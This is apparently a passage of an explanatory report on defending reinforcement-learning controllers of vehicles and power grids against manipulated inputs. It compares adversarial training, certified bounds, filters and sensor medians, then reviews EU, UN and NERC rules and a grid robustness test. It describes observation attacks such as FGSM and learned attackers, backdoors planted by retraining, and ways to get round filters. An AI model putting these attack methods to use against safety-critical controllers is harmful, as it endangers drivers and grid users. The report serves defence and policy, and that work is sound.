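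The results are still far from safe. Going by the figures, the whole team got through in between 52 and 78 per cent of runs when all three cars were under attack. The attacker also changed only the images, while each car's five other inputs, including its speed, steering and lane position, remained correct. Wang and colleagues report that performance also stays high without an attack, but they tested against the same kind of attack they had used in training.

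### What a guarantee covers

A certified bound is a proof that no perturbation within $\varepsilon$ can change a decision, or that none can reduce the reward by more than a stated amount. It holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the policy. Adversarial training provides no such proof, because the trained policy has only been shown to resist particular attacks.

Suppose a car's policy gives braking a score of 5.0 and accelerating a score of 3.2, and chooses the action with the higher score. An engineer proves from the network's weights that changing the readings by up to $\varepsilon$ can move either score by at most $20\varepsilon$. An attacker who lowers the braking score and raises the accelerating score can therefore narrow the 1.8 gap between them by at most $40\varepsilon$, so the car is certain to brake if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.045. At 0.05, the proof can't rule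 out an attack, but one may not exist.

It is difficult to prove tight limits of this kind for large networks. Wang and colleagues describe another approach, by Kumar and colleagues, which adds random noise to the agent's readings. If two states are close together, their noisy versions overlap so much that the policy can't respond to them very differently. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every reading, an attack changes the probability of any outcome by at most

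$$2\,\Phi\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and an attacker changes one reading by 0.02, the probability of a crash can rise by at most 8 percentage points. If the attacker changes all 26 readings of a car like CARRL's by that much, the limit is 39 points. Over all 30 steps of a left turn, it exceeds 99 points, which guarantees almost nothing. More noise would strengthen the guarantee but would also hide details that the car needs.

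Such a guarantee doesn't cover changes to the readings larger than $\varepsilon$, such as erasing an oncoming car, or changes to an action after the policy has chosen it. It also doesn't cover a hostile driver's real movements, because the readings of them are accurate. A decision that is guaranteed not to change can still be a bad one.

In the IGCARL study, the car trained with TD3 changed its acceleration the least among the ordinary and safety-trained cars when the researchers altered five sample observations. Yet it completed only 5 per cent of left turns under their attack at $\varepsilon=0.05$. Small changes in individual actions can add up over a drive, and a few samples don't represent every situation.

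Wang and colleagues note that these methods were designed for single agents. Zhu and colleagues' upper bound covers several compromised agents, but it can be extremely loose.

### Backups

Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, left the policy unchanged and passed its input through three filters. The first adds a little random noise to the readings. The second is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal readings, so it tends to remove unusual details. The third uses principal component analysis, which keeps only the main patterns in the data. The policy receives the average of the three results. The table shows the collision rate in two simulated driving tasks.

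| Condition | Motorway | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| FGSM, no filter | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| FGSM, best single filter | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, average of three filters | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The average did much better than any single filter, presumably because the filters' errors partly cancelled out. On the motorway, though, the car's reward recovered only to 18.38, compared with 30.63 without an attack.

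Mohan and colleagues calculated the attack against the policy alone. An attacker who knew about the filters could calculate the perturbation through the filters and the policy together, which would probably do more harm. Mohan and colleagues also don't report how the car drives with all three filters when nobody is attacking, so it is unclear how much the filters impair normal driving.

Three separate sensors provide independence that three filters on one sensor cannot, because a false reading from that sensor reaches all three filters. Suppose a camera, a radar and a laser scanner each measure a gap of 30 metres, and an attacker changes one measurement to 60. The average becomes 40 metres, but the median (the middle value) remains 30. If the attacker changes two measurements to 60, the median becomes 60. In general, the median of $2f+1$ sensors withstands false readings from any $f$ of them.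 This guarantee doesn't require a limit $\varepsilon$ on how far the attacker can change a reading. The defence requires extra equipment, and it fails if the sensors share a weakness, such as a data connection that the attacker controls.

A system can also hand control to a simpler program when something seems wrong. The voltage-control paper describes a scheme by Majumdar and colleagues that calculates settings from historical and forecast data and switches to local settings if an attacker compromises the system. Another, by Joseph and colleagues, regulates voltage without outside communication. In a comparison by Chen, Arnold and colleagues, small false readings hurt the conventional controller far less than the learned ones, which supports having a conventional fallback.

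It is hard to decide when to switch. A trigger that is too insensitive leaves the learned controller in charge during an attack, while an attacker can deliberately set off one that is too sensitive. A platoon that stops using radio messages has to leave larger gaps, which wastes road space and fuel. Stopping to ask for help also has drawbacks, as the San Francisco power cut showed.

### Learned agents as defenders

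Reinforcement learning can also train the defender. The voltage-control paper describes work by Roberts and colleagues on attacks that change the settings of some solar inverters. Their learned agent retunes the inverters the attacker hasn't reached, mainly by changing how strongly each reacts to voltage.

In the earlier example of an oscillating grid, an honest plant's delayed corrections widened the voltage swing to between 0.88 and 1.12 per unit. If a defender halves that plant's response, the voltage swings only between 0.91 and 1.09, which is within the permitted band. But the plant then corrects only half of an ordinary disturbance, so the defender should restore the normal setting once the attack ends.

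A defender of this kind can protect against several hijacked inverters if enough healthy ones remain. The voltage-control paper also describes related work by Wang and Pal, in which one agent learns the smallest changes that will destabilise a small grid of inverters and another learns to counter them.

However, a learned defender is itself a policy that an attacker can try to manipulate. If an attacker made it detect an oscillation that wasn't happening, it might weaken healthy inverters just when the grid needed them.

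### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Best evidence | Tested against an attacker who knew of it? | Cost without an attack | Several compromised agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGCARL | Success up from 68 to 87% at ε = 0.05 | Partly; same kind of attack as in training | About 4% slower than the fastest rival | Not tested |
| CARRL | Collisions down from 61 to 39% at ε = 0.07 | Partly; same kind as in training | 15% slower than PPO | Not tested |
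| Voltage control trained against PGD | Violations down from 5,437 to 0 | Partly; same settings as in training | None found | Not tested; one central agent |
| Malik's shield | Survival up from 50 to 158 steps after an outage | No attack tested | None found on the small grid | Not tested |
| Sun and Wang's algorithm | Proof that the average shortfall shrinks | Yes, in theory | Not measured | Yes, any fixed group |
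| R-CCMARL | Success of 78 to 90% with all cars attacked, up from 0 to 40% | Partly; same kind as in training | Small, according to its designers | Yes, up to all three cars |
| Certified bounds | Proof for every perturbation within ε | Yes, within ε | Noise or caution may reduce performance | Mostly single agents |
| Average of three filters | Collisions down from 0.69 to 0.02 when merging | No | Not reported | Not tested |
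| Median of independent sensors | Simple proof | Yes, if most sensors are sound | Extra equipment | Depends on each agent's sensors |
| Learned defenders | Simulated attacks on inverters | One trained against a learning attacker | Weaker voltage correction if left on | Yes, if enough healthy inverters remain |

Adversarial training has the best experimental record, but no experiment in this report shows a defence that withstands a new, well-informed attacker, has only minor drawbacks and protects a whole team of agents. Combining defences can help, but how much depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a hardened policy chooses a dangerous action in 10 per cent of attacks and a filter misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If the failures are independent, only 1 per cent of attacks succeed. If the same false reading misleads both, up to 10 per cent succeed, as many as without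 the filter. For a hardened policy, a filter with its own sensors is therefore more useful than a more sophisticated filter that uses the same data.

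## What do laws and testing rules require before deployment?

Developers can test any of these defences, but often do so only if a law or an approval authority demands it. European law will soon require some grid controllers to withstand manipulated inputs, but it does not specify how to test this or what result is good enough. The rules for cars and for North American grids have similar gaps.

### Grid controllers under the EU AI Act

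The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest technical requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including those intended as safety components in road traffic management or electricity supply. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property.

A learned controller that disconnects customers to prevent a voltage collapse clearly performs a safety function, while a program that charges a home battery when power is cheap probably doesn't. A topology agent is harder to classify. It protects lines from overload, but the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that the infrastructure can function without. A grid that relied on such an agent every five minutes would arguably need it, and the agent would so fall outside that description. Tjhay and colleagues treat congestion management as high-risk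 even when the agent only advises a dispatcher. The European Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from interaction with people or other systems. Developers must also take measures, where appropriate, against attacks on training data, attacks on pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the model err. That wording covers poisoning, backdoors and observation attacks, but less clearly covers an adversarial policy, which leaves the agent's readings accurate.

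These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force six days earlier moved the date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, to 2 December 2027. This later date applies to grid controllers. For AI built into products that certain EU safety laws regulate, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The developer of a grid controller normally assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to repeat the tests.

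### Cars need approval first

Neither date applies directly to cars, which the Act leaves to existing vehicle law. The Commission only has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Existing law requires type approval, in which an authority examines each model before the manufacturer may sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the procedure for fully automated vehicles.

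*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets out a separate approval for vehicle cybersecurity. Some countries outside Europe also apply UNECE's vehicle rules. A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, that it manages cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. For each model, it must then carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and do "appropriate and sufficient testing". The approval authority tests a vehicle to check that the protections exist, concentrating on the highest risks.

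An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider, and several match attacks from the driving experiments. These include false messages from other vehicles, blocked messages and interference with sensors. Another is the Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many vehicles, similar to the invented cars in Gao and colleagues' simulation. The annex also lists software "engineered to enable an attack", which would include a policy with a backdoor. None of the threats is specific to learned policies, but manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk.

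Under Regulation 155, each national authority chooses the minimum performance it will accept and reports its choice to the other authorities, which have 14 days to comment. Manufacturers must notify the authority of any change that affects a vehicle's cybersecurity performance. Retraining a driving policy could be such a change, since *Stop-and-Go* showed that retraining can plant a backdoor, but a manufacturer might see it as a routine update.

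### New rules for driverless cars

In June 2026, a UN forum voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals.

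The 1958 version was not yet in force in October 2026. United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13, do so. The 1998 version has no effect in a country until that country brings it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American vehicle safety regulator, explains that a country that decides not to do this must give its reasons in writing.

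A manufacturer will have to submit a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. It must also run an audited safety management system and monitor its cars on the road. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on these three requirements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to *Information on the amendments introduced*, from GlobalAutoRegs' online collection of vehicle regulations.

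A safety case could include a strong attack test. For example, a manufacturer could train an attacker against its finished policy at a left turn and report how often the car crashed. Alternatively, it could argue that its sensors are protected well enough to make such a test unnecessary, and the authority would have to judge whether that argument is convincing.

The cybersecurity requirements are still changing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UNECE task force planned to review the new regulation's cyber requirements in September 2026, along with changes to Regulation 155 on the remote operation of automated cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal that manufacturers report any cyber threat to a safety-relevant control unit, even if no attacker has compromised the unit.

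National approaches differ. China's representative said its regulation is based on the UN draft but has additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). American manufacturers certify their own cars instead of seeking type approval, and Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes further regulatory relief for them in the first half of 2026. On 31 July, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and invited comments for a year. Possible topics include safety cases, remote assistance and dealing with emergency services, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Waymo had problems with the last two during the San Francisco power cut.

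### Grid standards in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, which apply to learned controllers as they do to any other software. Its planning standard, TPL-001, requires planners to check the N-1 rule and simulate certain combined losses. The standard mentions a successful cyberattack only as one way a region might lose two power stations at once. Simulating that loss doesn't show what happens when a controller stays in service and keeps sending wrong commands.

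NERC's CIP cybersecurity standards cover computer systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that switches lines every five minutes would probably qualify, but one that helps engineers plan for next year would not. Utilities must restrict access to these systems, keep their software up to date and prepare for incidents. Before connecting new equipment to the most critical systems, they must check it for vulnerabilities. This check targets weaknesses such as open network ports, so an agent could pass it and still disconnect the wrong line when a reading is slightly off.

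Another CIP standard protects data sent between control centres from alteration. This protection would block some observation attacks, but not one that falsifies a reading at a substation before it reaches the first control centre.

Guidance written specifically for AI is voluntary. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, use it only where the benefits justify those risks, test it, keep people able to oversee it, and make sure it can fail safely.

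### One worked-out test

Tjhay and colleagues designed their test because the AI Act requires robustness but doesn't provide a way to measure it. They give a grid agent false readings but leave the simulated grid unchanged, so any damage has to come through the agent's decisions. They compare the agent's performance with and without the false readings.

Three programs produce the false readings:

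- A random program imitates ordinary faults. At each five-minute step it may pick one reading and either set it to zero, as if the meter had failed, or multiply it by a random factor. A fault lasts half an hour on average.
- A gradient program alters readings at every step, by up to 10 per cent, to lower the score of the agent's best action.
- A learned attacker, trained against the agent, chooses when and how to interfere. It can replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, or use FGSM to push the agent towards a particular action.

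Robustness here means how well the agent keeps performing while its readings are false. The basic measure is the total reward lost,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}R_k^{u}-\sum_{k=0}^{K}R_k^{p}$$

where $R_k^{u}$ is the reward at step $k$ with true readings and $R_k^{p}$ the reward with false ones. The researchers also count the steps before a blackout and the decisions that change. A similarity score from 0 to 1 compares each changed decision with the original, based on which substations and connections they affect. Dividing the total reward by the number of actions taken exposes an agent that keeps the grid running only through a lot of needless switching.

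Resilience means how far performance falls and how well it recovers. Degradation time runs from the start of the disturbance to the lowest reward, and restoration time from there to the highest reward that follows. In one example, the reward fell for about 190 steps, or 16 hours, and recovered over the next 110. The area between the two reward curves combines the depth and length of the loss. The researchers also track how closely the grid's actual state matches its state in the undisturbed run, using cosine similarity:

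$$\frac{\sum_i s_i^{adv}s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i^{adv})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}$$

$s_i$ is one quantity describing the grid in the undisturbed run, and $s_i^{adv}$ is the same quantity in the disturbed run. The result is 1 when the two states have the same pattern.

The test used a ready-made agent for the 14-substation grid. The table shows averages over 35 episodes of up to four weeks each.

| Source of false readings | Survival and total reward (% of normal) | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity of changed decisions | Steps for the grid's state to recover |
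|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% chance of a new fault per step | Above 90 | 6.1 | 0.005 | 331 |
| Random, new fault every step | Below 90 on at least one | 33.7 | 0.004 | 304 |
| Gradient | Above 90 | 1.7 | 0.240 | 452 |
| Learned attacker | Below 30 | 53.4 | 0.025 | 1,057 |

The gradient attack changed fewer than two in a thousand of the agent's decisions, and the new decisions were fairly similar to the originals. Under the learned attacker, the same agent kept the grid running for less than a third of its normal time. When the grid's state recovered, it took more than three and a half days on average.

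The learned attacker's result may overstate the danger to a real control room. The attacker's FGSM perturbations are limited to 10 per cent, but it also replaces some readings with zero or a very large number, and the limit doesn't cover those. State estimation should usually catch these replacements. Tjhay and colleagues don't report how much of the damage came from each kind of change.

The resilience measures also need work. The area between the reward curves, per 1,000 steps, was 47 when the chance of a random fault was 20 per cent, 146 at 40 per cent and 55 at 60 per cent, so it doesn't track the severity of the disturbance. It was 109 for the learned attacker, which makes that attack look milder than random faults at 40 per cent. This may be because the measure leaves out what the grid loses after a blackout. The researchers haven't set thresholds for certification, but plan to work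 them out with the people who would have to rely on the agent.

### Adaptive attackers and groups

The table compares what each rule or method requires. An adaptive attacker here is one trained or designed against the finished system, including its defences.

| Rule or method | Status in October 2026 | Adaptive attacker | Several compromised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to grid controllers from December 2027 | Not specified | Not specified, though faults from interaction with other systems count |
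| UN Regulation 155 | In force | Not specified; testing must be "sufficient" | Not specified; approval concerns one vehicle type at a time |
| UN rules on automated driving | Likely in force from early 2027 | Apparently left to the safety case | Apparently left to the safety case |
| NERC standards | In force | No | No; planners study lost components, not wrong decisions |
| Guidance on AI in operational technology | Voluntary | No duty to test | No duty to test |
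| Tjhay and colleagues | Research method | Yes, but the agent had no defence to adapt to | No; one agent |

The wording is general for practical reasons. The driving rules are meant to avoid a patchwork of national ones, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and so many countries would have found it harder to agree on a detailed test. The rules also have to suit robotaxis, lorries and designs that don't exist yet. Siddartha Khastgir, a researcher in automated driving, calls them "technology neutral" in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The AI Act leaves the technical detail to standards bodies, and the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties largely because those standards were late.

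Requiring a fixed test could also do harm. If a law had required Tjhay and colleagues' gradient attack, their agent would probably have passed, and developers would have had little reason to try stronger attacks. But a generally worded law lets developers choose the attack, and those who want approval have an incentive to choose a weak one.

A rule could specify the attacker's access and computing budget instead of a particular attack, and require an independent team to train a new attacker against each finished system. For cooperating controllers, the rule would also have to specify how many the attacker may control at once.
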